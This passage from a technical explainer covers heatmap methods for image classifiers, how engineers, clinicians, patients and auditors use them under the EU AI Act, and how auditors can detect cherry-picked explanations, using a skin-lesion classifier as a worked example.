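| Selvaraju and colleagues | 43 and 54 online workers | Pixel-level pictures with and without Grad-CAM | No |
| Kares and colleagues | 166 technology graduates | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME | No |
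| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | No AI, heatmap, then diagnosis | No |
| Labarta and colleagues | 455 online participants | Colours and explanation method | No |
| Krebs and colleagues | One pathologist | Original CAM and HiResCAM | No |
| A study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues | 16 clinicians | Level of the feature maps and colouring | Yes |

The last study comes closest to testing layers with real users. Clinicians were more accurate with maps from lower-level features in traditional colours than with higher-level alternatives. This is surprising, because maps from shallow layers usually do worse in tests without people. The finer detail may have helped the clinicians, but the study had only 16 readers and also varied the colouring, so the result is too weak to justify abandoning the usual choice of the last layer. All the readers were clinicians, so the study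 can't show whether engineers need a different layer.

There is also little evidence on CAM methods. One study in the review used Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM, but it measured clinicians' understanding, trust and preferences, not their diagnoses. The review's list of 33 methods does not include Ablation-CAM or HiResCAM. Saporta and colleagues compared three CAM methods, but nobody in their study used the maps to make a decision.

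No experiment in this section supports showing engineers heatmaps from one layer and doctors heatmaps from another. To test that idea, researchers could show both groups heatmaps from the same classifier and randomly vary the layer. Engineers would look for a planted fault and doctors would diagnose patients, with some wrong predictions among the cases. Each task would also need a group that sees the predictions without heatmaps, because even the best layer's heatmaps might be worse than none.

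## What providers, users and affected people need

Without experiments that compare engineers with doctors, the case for giving them different explanations rests on reasoning about their tasks, on what people ask for and on the law. Samek and Müller (2019) argued in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the right amount of detail depends on who receives the explanation.

### Coarse maps for users, detail for developers

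For image classifiers, Samek and Müller suggested giving ordinary users a map that roughly highlights the most relevant regions. Software could smooth the map or adjust its contrast to make it easier to read. They accepted that this discards information because they expected simple maps to help people trust the technology. Developers who want to improve a model may need all the available information, including evidence against the class, at the highest resolution.

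Institutions such as hospitals and the US Food and Drug Administration might care more about patterns across many patients than about single predictions. One way to find such patterns is to group similar heatmaps, so that each group represents one strategy of the classifier. Samek and Müller describe a classifier, trained on a well-known photograph collection, whose heatmaps for "horse" fell into four groups. One showed the horse and rider, and another showed hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two showed a copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The organisers and participants of the competition that used these photographs had overlooked the tag for years.

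The horse example supports the advice about aggregated patterns, because grouping the maps exposed a real fault. Samek and Müller offered no data from readers for the rest of their argument, and later experiments cast doubt on parts of it. Trust is a poor goal for a user's map, since people can trust heatmaps without judging predictions any better, and a map that raises trust in wrong predictions as well as correct ones could do harm.

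The advice about resolution is also harder to follow with class activation maps than it sounds. A finer grid usually requires an earlier target layer, whose map is often noisier and not just a sharper version of the last layer's map. An engineer may therefore learn more from comparing several layers than from using the finest one. A clinician may need more detail than an engineer, because checking the border of a small mole requires a finer map than checking whether the classifier used the background.

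### Roles, expertise and goals

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later, more detailed lists of readers, both from 2021. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Langer and colleagues distinguished users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Mohseni and colleagues divided the people who use explanations by expertise into novices, data experts and AI experts.

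The same person can fall into different categories on the two lists. A consultant with 20 years on the ward is an expert in medicine but usually a novice in machine learning. The consultant can judge whether a highlighted shadow looks like pneumonia, but may not know that the colours show relative rather than absolute strength.

People with the same job title can also need explanations for different purposes. A dermatologist using a classifier to decide whether to remove a patient's mole needs an explanation of one prediction. A dermatologist helping the hospital choose between two products needs error rates and recurring patterns, and one sorting a provider's errors into types needs much the same maps as an engineer. Samek and Müller also separated the recipient of an explanation from its purpose, and noted that "why this class?" and "why this class rather than that one?" need different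 answers.

What an explanation contains should therefore depend more on the reader's task than on their job title, while its wording and display should depend on the reader's expertise. Roles still matter because they determine who is legally required to supply information to whom.

### A decision support system for intensive care

Hummel and colleagues analysed these roles for a real system still in development. When an intensive care unit is full and a new patient needs a bed, a coordinator must decide who can move to another ward. Experienced clinicians rely partly on intuition, but less experienced assistant doctors sometimes have to make the decision. The system predicts how much longer each patient will need intensive care, along with the probabilities of death and readmission, but does not recommend whom to move.

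The developers trained a deep neural network on patient data from 2017 to 2024, including vital signs such as heart rate and oxygen saturation. To learn what clinicians needed, the team held a workshop with clinicians and machine learning researchers, interviewed several clinicians and followed one on a ward round. Legal and technical specialists compared the results with the EU AI Act in workshops and meetings between March 2024 and January 2025. The team of five included two people from the company that was building the system.

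They matched the people around the system to both sets of roles:

| People in the case | Role in Langer and colleagues' list | Role under the AI Act | Main needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers and engineers | Developer | Provider | Reliability, performance |
| Hospital management | Deployer | Deployer | Acceptance by clinicians, legal compliance |
| Clinicians | User | Natural persons | Interpretability, usability, appropriate reliance |
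| Patients | Affected parties | Natural persons | Correctness, fairness |
| Authorities | Regulator | Several bodies, including national authorities | Compliance |

The paper describes no interviews with patients or regulators, so the entries for them are the team's own analysis. The clinicians' needs have better support, although the paper doesn't report how many clinicians took part.

Hummel and colleagues' example of an explanation is a heatmap made with SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values for a model's inputs. It shows the five measurements that mattered most over 14 hours, with values that lengthened the predicted stay in red and those that shortened it in green. The heatmap has no target layer, so it is not a class activation map. The developers chose a method that would work with any network because they expected to retrain theirs and perhaps change its design. A team that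 uses class activation maps must choose a new target layer and repeat its tests when the design changes.

Clinicians need to question predictions, and the heatmap helps them do so. If the system predicts a short stay for a very ill patient, the heatmap might show that the prediction rested on a few hours of normal oxygen readings, which a clinician could recognise as the effect of ventilation. But Hummel and colleagues stress that an explanation does not establish whether a prediction is right, so the clinician still has to judge that.

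The team linked the explanations to three duties under the AI Act. The explanations could reduce the risk that clinicians rely on the system uncritically (Article 9), help the hospital interpret the output (Article 13) and support human oversight (Article 14). The team based these arguments on the design and reported no test of whether the heatmap helped clinicians make better decisions or notice more wrong predictions.

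A heatmap does not fulfil other duties, such as showing that the training data were suitable, keeping the system's logs, protecting it from attack and setting up quality management. It also does not meet the patients' needs in the table, since a prediction with a clear explanation can still be wrong or unfair. Under Article 27, the hospital must also assess the risks to patients' fundamental rights before it starts using the system. That assessment concerns patients as a group, so an explanation of one patient's prediction contributes little. Hummel and colleagues expect explanations to provide some of the documentation but warn against using them to make an unsuitable system look acceptable.

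### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and access to essential services, or because product safety law listed in Annex I applies to it. The parts of the Act that matter most for explanations are *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 86* and *Annex IV*, which the European Commission publishes online.

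| Provision | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions for use |
| Article 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | People who oversee the system | The means to understand, question and override the output |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of a decision |
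| Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and assessment bodies | Technical documentation |

The Commission's 2021 draft used "user" for the organisation that the final Act calls the deployer. The duty to inform "users" that older papers refer to was therefore a duty to inform an organisation, such as a hospital, and not necessarily the doctor at the screen.

Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people. They must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". They must also state what computing resources the system needs, so a provider that builds in Score-CAM would have to list hardware that Grad-CAM doesn't need.

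Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to follow it and stay aware of automation bias. A heatmap alone is unlikely to achieve this, given the experiments in which explanations failed to reduce reliance on wrong predictions. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

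Annex IV requires the provider to document its main design choices and the reasons for them, its test procedures, and the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. If a heatmap is one of those measures, this documentation is a natural place to record the method, the exact target layer and the tests used to choose them.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" when they are subject to a decision based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, a European federation of consumer organisations, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision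 making* (2026) that the answer must enable people to challenge the decision. This is the federation's demand about how to apply the article, not settled law.

These provisions describe what people must be able to do with a system, and none of them requires a heatmap. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, and Hummel and colleagues point out that the Act specifies neither methods nor thresholds. The same articles apply to systems that process text, medical records or job applications, most of which have no image on which to overlay a heatmap. A provider could meet the requirements without a heatmap, and could still fail to meet them if it supplies a misleading one.

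### Which dates apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), also known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for systems covered through Annex I, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review, apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86 or Annex IV.

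Article 86 is in a different chapter, which kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. On that reading, the right has little practical effect before then.

The regulation also changed the Act so that a provider that put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For products under Annex I, the Commission can also limit duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so the exact duties for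 medical devices could still change.

### An example: a skin-lesion classifier

One example is a classifier built on ResNet-50 that scores close-up photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, harmless mole and several other conditions. If medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, the classifier is high-risk through Annex I, and Articles 13 and 14 will apply from August 2028. Article 86 covers only Annex III, so it would not give the patient a right to an explanation. The patient could have that right if a public health service used the output to decide who is eligible for treatment, because Annex III includes eligibility for healthcare services.

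The designs below draw on experiments with X-rays, tissue slides and everyday photographs. Applying them to skin lesions is an inference that a team would have to test with its own classifier and readers.

#### The provider's engineer

The engineer wants to know why the classifier fails, so they start with a large set of errors. If it misclassifies 600 of 10,000 test photographs, the engineer compares these with 600 correct predictions, because a region that is equally bright in both groups' activation maps probably doesn't explain the errors.

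The engineer needs only one map at the last stage of ResNet-50, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same result there. At each of the three earlier stages, the engineer makes two maps, using HiResCAM and LayerCAM, which both apply gradients cell by cell. That makes seven maps per class. The engineer explains two classes per image: the predicted and correct classes for each error, and the top two classes for each correct prediction. For 1,200 images, the total is 1,200 × 7 × 2 = 16,800 maps. At Grad-CAM's measured 0.028 seconds per map, these would take about eight minutes on one older graphics card. The actual time may be somewhat longer, because gradients for early layers must pass back through more of the network. Score-CAM would take 81 minutes for the last stage alone.

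The engineer also keeps the values from before the ReLU, as Samek and Müller's advice about negative evidence implies. If the classifier missed a melanoma, the cause may be a region that lowered the melanoma score, which the finished heatmap would not show.

Nobody can study 16,800 maps one by one, so the engineer groups similar maps, as in the horse example. Suppose one group contains the maps for 90 harmless moles that the classifier called melanoma, with heat along the lower edge of each photograph, where a ruler lies. Doctors may have placed rulers more often beside lesions that already worried them. The engineer covers the ruler in all 90 photographs, and the prediction changes in 60. When she covers an equally large patch of bare skin instead, the prediction changes in only five. The maps helped her decide what to cover, but this comparison is much stronger evidence that the classifier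 relies on the ruler.

Heatmaps can miss faults that are not tied to one part of the image. If the classifier performs worse on dark skin or on photographs from one type of camera, the maps may still highlight the lesion every time. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with blurred backgrounds. The engineer therefore also needs error rates for each skin tone, clinic and camera, whatever the heatmaps show.

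Experiments support several parts of this design, including that cell-by-cell gradients are useful at earlier layers, that gradient-based maps take little compute, and that grouping helps. The claim that engineers find more faults with seven maps than with one is based on reasoning, not experiments. Extra maps could also distract them or make it easy to find a plausible explanation for every error.

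#### The clinician

The dermatologist has only a few minutes with the patient, so a single map from a fixed method and layer saves time. It also prevents anyone from trying settings until the highlighted area covers the lesion. For this network, Grad-CAM at the last stage is a reasonable starting point because it is fast and the slower methods have shown no consistent advantage. The provider should still compare the last stage with other layers on held-out photographs before choosing.

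The last stage has only seven cells across the image. If the photograph shows 20 millimetres of skin, each cell covers about 2.9 millimetres, so a mole six millimetres wide spans roughly two cells. The map can indicate that the classifier used the mole and not the ruler, but not whether the evidence came from the mole's border or its centre, which a dermatologist may well want to know. Smoothing the map will not add that detail, so if the distinction matters, the provider needs a finer map that has passed its own faithfulness tests.

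The viewer should name the class that the map explains and show the prediction along with it, since heatmaps shown before the diagnosis brought no benefit in Rainey and colleagues' experiment. The dermatologist should also be able to hide the colours and see the plain photograph. A short note beside the map could state its limits:

> Brighter areas contributed more to the score for melanoma. The map is accurate only to within several millimetres and does not outline the lesion. A bright lesion does not mean the result is correct.

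The note's first two sentences follow from how the map works. The last is included because of the evidence on automation bias, but nobody knows whether dermatologists would read the note or act on it.

Before release, the provider should compare dermatologists who see the prediction and the map with dermatologists who see only the prediction. The test should include enough wrong predictions to measure whether the map helps dermatologists reject them. If the map does not help, as in several earlier experiments, the provider has good reason to leave it out of the clinician's view, and Articles 13 and 14 do not require a heatmap there.

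#### The patient

A patient who wants to understand or dispute a decision needs to know what the software did, what the doctor did and how often the software is wrong. A heatmap shows none of this. It would probably be bright over the mole whether the prediction was right or wrong, and most patients can't judge whether the highlighted area justifies surgery.

Even where Article 86 does not apply, its two elements, the system's role and the main elements of the decision, make a useful outline for a statement in words. With invented figures, it might read:

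> Dr Weber recommends removing the mole on your shoulder because it has grown since your last visit and has an uneven border. A computer program also assessed a photograph of the mole and rated it as suspicious. In tests, the program missed 8 of every 100 melanomas and gave a false alarm for 20 of every 100 harmless moles. Dr Weber had recommended removal before seeing the program's result. You can ask for a second opinion.

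The sentence about the order of events shows the patient how much the software mattered. The hospital could make it checkable by having doctors record their own opinion before the result appears. The error rates must come from the provider, which is one reason the instructions under Article 13 matter to patients who will never read them.

EU data protection law may also provide a right to explanation. According to an opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc, that right is equivalent to the newer one in Article 86 and is likely to limit Article 86's practical effect. But it concerns automated decision-making, so it may not help a patient whose doctor made the decision. For such patients, the statement would be good practice more than a clear legal duty.

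The preference for words over heatmaps rests on reasoning and the wording of the law. The heatmap experiments tested clinicians, students, graduates and online workers, not patients disputing a decision about their own care. Samek and Müller suggested that an explanation can make patients feel better by involving them in the decision, even if they have no medical knowledge. To check whether its statement does more than reassure patients, a hospital could ask them to explain in their own words what the program contributed and what they could challenge.

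## Explanations that an auditor can rely on

A doctor or patient asks about one result, but an auditor has to judge a whole system, often from material that its provider supplies. The provider wants the system to pass, so it may have an interest in how the heatmaps look. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, expect auditors and regulators to need more formal and better documented explanations than users do, and list cherry-picking among the causes of harmful explanations.

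### When interests conflict

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting everyone has the same goal, as when engineers debug their own model or a company develops a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting the goals conflict, as when a bank that has refused a loan gains from an explanation the applicant can't contest. A company can be in both settings at once if it cooperates with doctors but has a conflict of interest with the regulator that decides whether it may sell the product.

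Bordt and colleagues start by arguing that one prediction can have many defensible explanations. They explained one prediction about a person's income with four algorithms and got different results for which facts mattered most. On a credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, each describing a change that would have reversed the decision. The provider can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. A linear model and a random forest made the same prediction about diabetes 94 per cent of the time, but their explanations could differ even when the predictions matched.

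According to Bordt and colleagues, no true explanation exists that could settle disagreements between explanation methods. Sanity checks can rule out a method whose output doesn't depend on the model, but they can't establish which of two reasonable methods is more correct. A provider can therefore pick the explanation that suits it and defend the choice. An auditor must be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs even to check whether an explanation relates to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor with this access should test the model's decisions directly and ignore the provider's explanations.

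Their examples are tables of personal data, and the argument applies only partly to heatmaps. The provider of an image classifier can defend many different choices of method, target layer and smoothing, and can choose to explain either the class score or the probability. But some questions about heatmaps have exact answers. At the last stage of ResNet-50, the original CAM divides the class score exactly among 49 cells, and an auditor can check a provider's map against that division. No such division exists for the pixels or for earlier layers.

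Direct tests are also harder to design for images. A table of loan applicants has a column for sex, so an auditor can compare the results for men and women without an explanation method. A photograph has only pixel values, and none is labelled "ruler" or "metal token", so the auditor has to suspect a cue before testing for it. Heatmaps can suggest such cues, as they did with the copyright tag in the horse photographs. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. Their argument against relying on a provider's heatmaps is therefore strong, but it gives auditors much less reason to avoid making their own.

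*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for customers to verify explanations from a model that the provider wants to keep secret. Before any customer sends an input, the provider commits to fixed model weights and explanation settings. The commitment hides the weights, but the provider can't change them later without detection. With each explanation, the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the explanation came from the committed model and settings, which the customer can check without seeing the weights. LIME, the explanation method used, needs random samples, so both sides contribute to the random numbers and the provider can't rerun it until a convenient result appears.

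Making a proof for a neural network took at most 1.5 minutes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The networks tested were fully connected, so the proving and checking times for a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 are unknown. The proof prevents a provider from swapping models or settings between cases. It can't show that the settings were good, or that the provider tried no others before committing.

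### Choosing among 24 heatmaps

Suppose a provider can make heatmaps with six methods at each of ResNet-50's four stages, or 24 maps per image, and each map has an independent 10 per cent chance of looking reassuring, for instance because the heat covers the lesion. The chance that none of them looks reassuring is 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent, so the provider will find at least one reassuring map for about 92 per cent of images. If the provider can also choose between class score and probability, and turn smoothing on or off, it has 96 maps per image and will almost always find one.

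Real maps are correlated because they come from the same image and network, and methods applied at the same layer combine the same feature maps. At the last stage of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps. If the 24 maps offered only as much variety as five independent ones, the chance of finding a reassuring map would be 41 per cent. If all 24 were the same, it would be 10 per cent. The 92 per cent figure assumes independent maps and is therefore too high for real ones, but a provider could still mislead an auditor by choosing among correlated maps.

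Fixing the method and layer before anyone sees the maps solves the problem because it leaves the provider with only one map per image. In an audit of 200 images, about 20 maps would then look reassuring, compared with 184 if the provider could pick the best of 24 independent maps for each image. Most of that increase comes from choosing separately for each image. A provider that could choose after seeing all the results, but had to use the same method and layer for every image, would get about 28 reassuring maps.

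That last figure holds only if every combination is equally likely to reassure. In practice, some methods brighten the main object more often than others, regardless of what the model relied on, and a provider could commit to one of these in advance. The auditor should therefore choose the method and layer, or at least see the faithfulness tests behind the provider's choice. The auditor should also select the images, since a provider with fixed settings could still show only its best cases. These precautions don't fully protect the auditor, because developers can train a model to give misleading heatmaps.

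### Detecting a selective choice afterwards

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an auditor can detect cherry-picking after the fact. The paper defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the criterion the provider was supposed to use. The provider can hide this by looking at all the explanations before announcing a different, equally respectable criterion that favours its preferred explanation.

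In one case, a provider wants to avoid any explanation that involves sex, relationship or marital status, but tells the auditor that it chooses the explanation with the fewest changes. The auditor has the provider's code and reruns the procedure for ten people without finding a discrepancy. It takes a check of 100 people to find eight explanations that do not meet the stated criterion.

An auditor without the code would have to rely on quality scores, which are a poor guide. Hinns and colleagues ran the same explanation method with different random seeds, once with all features available and once with the sensitive ones excluded. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive features scored better on average, even though they concealed what an auditor would want to know.

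Grad-CAM needs no random seed, so its heatmaps are easier to reproduce than explanations that depend on one. But a successful rerun shows only that the heatmap follows from the stated settings, and the provider may have tried 23 other combinations of settings first. Hinns and colleagues recommend that each field agree on standard settings in advance instead of trying to detect cherry-picking later. For heatmaps, a provider could file its method and exact target layer with the auditor before the auditor picks the test images.

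### Heatmaps on wrong predictions

When a heatmap highlights a diseased area, an auditor may take this as a sign that the prediction is correct. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of finding. They made 1,528 heatmaps for DenseNet-121, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, and the vision transformer Swin-B. They used Integrated Gradients rather than a CAM method, so their exact figures may not hold for Grad-CAM.

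For errors in which the network predicted the wrong disease, Zain and colleagues compared the heat inside the radiologists' boxes with a null value, the amount expected from a map unrelated to the finding. For example, a uniform map puts 10 per cent of its heat into a box that covers 10 per cent of the image. The heat inside the boxes exceeded the null by 9.8 per cent overall, far more than chance would explain, so the maps tended to highlight a real abnormality even though the label was wrong.

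The researchers also divided missed findings into "attentive" misses, where the heatmap still highlighted the finding, and "blind" ones, where it did not. For Swin-B, 51.4 per cent of misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. The distinction could help an auditor decide what to examine next. An attentive miss may result from the threshold for reporting a finding or from confusion with another disease, while a blind miss may result from gaps in the training data.

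Even on correct predictions, at most 15.3 per cent of the heat fell inside the boxes. DenseNet-121 narrowly failed the weight-randomisation check, so its maps are the least trustworthy of the three. The study covers one dataset and leaves out three important findings, among them pneumothorax (air around the lung). Still, it gives auditors good reason to compare every overlap score with a null value and to include wrong predictions in their sample, since an audit of correct predictions alone would not show that wrong ones come with equally plausible maps.

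### Summarising maps by class

An auditor cannot judge a system by looking through thousands of heatmaps one at a time. *ConsensusXAI*, a 2026 framework for medical images, summarises them by class. Its Consensus Alignment Score measures how consistent the explanations are across images of the same class, and a consensus heatmap shows what they have in common. The framework also clusters images by the network's internal representations to find the dominant patterns. Its developers tested it on four datasets from two types of medical imaging and report that it gave more useful results than standard measures of image similarity and overlap.

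Clustering matters because an average can hide a fault that affects a minority of images. Suppose 90 of 1,000 maps for "melanoma" have a value of 1 over a ruler at the lower edge of the photograph, and the other 910 have a value of 0 there. The average map has a value of 0.09 at that spot, which a reader would hardly notice. If those 90 maps formed their own cluster, the cluster's average would show the ruler at full brightness.

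However, consistent maps don't guarantee that a classifier is sound. A pneumonia classifier that always relied on a metal token in the same corner of the image would have very consistent maps, while a sound classifier might have inconsistent ones because pneumonia can appear in different parts of the lung. An auditor should use the score to decide which classes to investigate, then cover the suspicious region to test whether the predictions change.

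### Guidance for internal auditors

Many organisations that use AI have internal auditors, who check AI controls independently of the people who run them. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues explain how these auditors can use explanations to check compliance with the Act, although the Act does not require their involvement. The advice comes from the consulting firm Protiviti and separates the question of whether a control is well designed from whether it works in practice.

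To assess the design, the auditor reads the organisation's policies and technical documentation and asks whether the explanations suit the system's purpose and its users' knowledge. Damen and colleagues treat the lack of any way to explain a system's outputs as a design deficiency, which may be serious enough to end the review. This is stricter than the Act's wording, which calls for explanatory information only where applicable.

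To find out whether the controls work, the auditor examines logs of the system's decisions, staff interventions and changes to the model or data. The auditor also checks that the people overseeing the system have the training and authority to override it and can report faults. If the system lacks explanations, or the auditor wants an independent check, Damen and colleagues suggest adding an explanation method during the audit, probably with outside experts. Bordt and colleagues likewise advise examiners to run their own tests.

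Damen and colleagues also want explanations to include information about performance, and their own example shows why. Their model for classifying loans as good or bad was right for 74 per cent of 200 test loans. According to their table, 165 of the loans were good, so calling every loan good would have been right 82.5 per cent of the time. The LIME explanation for one loan lists a low checking account and a low age as the main reasons for a bad rating. An auditor might rightly question the use of age, but could not tell from this explanation that the model performs so poorly.

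The article discusses LIME and SHAP but not class activation maps. An auditor who follows it for an image classifier would still need to decide which layer to use and how to test the maps.

### What the provider should record

An auditor can't repeat or challenge a heatmap without knowing how the provider made it. Eshghi and colleagues propose a minimal "evaluation card" for research papers, because papers on CAM methods differ in so many settings that readers can't compare their results. The card would also suit an audit. For the skin-lesion classifier, a provider might fill it in like this:

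| Item on the card | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | ResNet-50, last block of layer4 |
| Target | Class score for melanoma, before softmax |
| Normalisation | Each map divided by its own maximum |
| Threshold | None |
| Passes | One forward, one backward |
| Outside aids | None |
| Metrics | ROAD on 1,000 held-out photographs |

"Outside aids" are programs that reshape the map after the CAM method has produced it. For example, a segmentation model such as SAM can fit the heatmap to the outline of a mole. That outline comes from SAM, so it is not evidence that the classifier recognised the mole's border.

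The auditor can use the number of passes to check the other entries. Score-CAM needs 2,049 passes at ResNet-50's last stage but 257 at the first, so a card that lists Score-CAM, the last stage and 257 passes must contain an error. For an audit, the provider should add the model and software versions, the date it finalized the settings, the other settings it tried and the rule for selecting images. The auditor can't verify that the list of other settings is complete, but a provider that signs it takes responsibility for any omissions.

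*Explanation Cards* deal with what a reader may conclude from an explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want providers to work this out in advance, so that users don't have to. Their card for a refused loan contains:

- the decision and the suggested remedy, which is to raise savings to 100 Deutschmarks;
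- the conditions under which the remedy stays valid, namely savings above that amount and no new checking account;
- changes that could make it fail, such as a new job or more dependants;
- the group of similar applicants to whom the same advice applies.

A second card is for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. It includes a plot of how the prediction changes with age among similar patients, with upper and lower limits. If the limits are far apart, the doctor knows not to read a trend into the plot.

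Günther and colleagues designed the cards for tabular data and for users, and have not yet tested them with people. The idea could still help auditors, because they can check each statement on a card. For example, a card for a heatmap might state that shifting the photograph by four pixels moves the brightest spot by no more than one cell. An auditor could test this on a few hundred new photographs and count the failures.

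An earlier format for heatmap methods, *Saliency Cards* (2022), describes each method by ten attributes, which cover how the method works, how it responds to changes in the model or data, and how people perceive the result. Such a card could support a provider's choice of Grad-CAM over Score-CAM, but it describes the method in general, so it would not show which layer produced a particular map.

### What an auditor can do with and without the model

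Every CAM method combines the network's internal feature maps, so an auditor who receives only the classifier's scores can't make a class activation map. The tests an auditor can run therefore depend on how much access they have to the network.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished heatmaps | Look for patterns and contradictions with the provider's records | Recompute the maps or test their faithfulness |
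| Scores for any image | Measure error rates, cover regions, run deletion tests on the provider's maps | Make a class activation map |
| Scores, last-layer feature maps and final weights | Make the original CAM and Grad-CAM for a network like ResNet-50 | Examine earlier layers |
| The whole model | Use any method and layer, randomise the weights | Prove that the provider withheld nothing |

An auditor who has access only to the model's scores can still run the most important tests, which compare error rates between hospitals, cameras or skin tones. The auditor can also make a rough heatmap by covering one square of the image at a time. A grid of 7 by 7 squares takes 50 queries per image, including one for the uncovered image. For 1,000 images that is 50,000 queries, or about 83 minutes at ten queries per second. As in the ruler test, the auditor should also cover areas of the same size elsewhere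 for comparison.

A provider that wants to protect its model could release only the last layer's feature maps, which take 0.4 MB per image for ResNet-50, and the weights of the final linear layer. The auditor can then compute the original CAM and check that its cells average to the class score, apart from the bias. The auditor could also compute Score-CAM, which needs only the feature maps of the original image and the scores of 2,048 masked copies. But the auditor would have to trust that the feature maps came from the network in use, because the provider could invent numbers that average to the right score.

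An auditor who has the whole model no longer needs the provider's heatmaps. Access to the training images also helps, because the auditor can then check whether a suspected cue, such as a ruler, occurs more often with one diagnosis. Bordt and colleagues warn that such a review takes a great deal of skilled work, even when the provider discloses everything. A provider that refuses to hand over the weights could let the auditor run tests on the provider's machines. The auditor should then send the same images to the product on sale and compare the scores, to check that the product uses the tested model.
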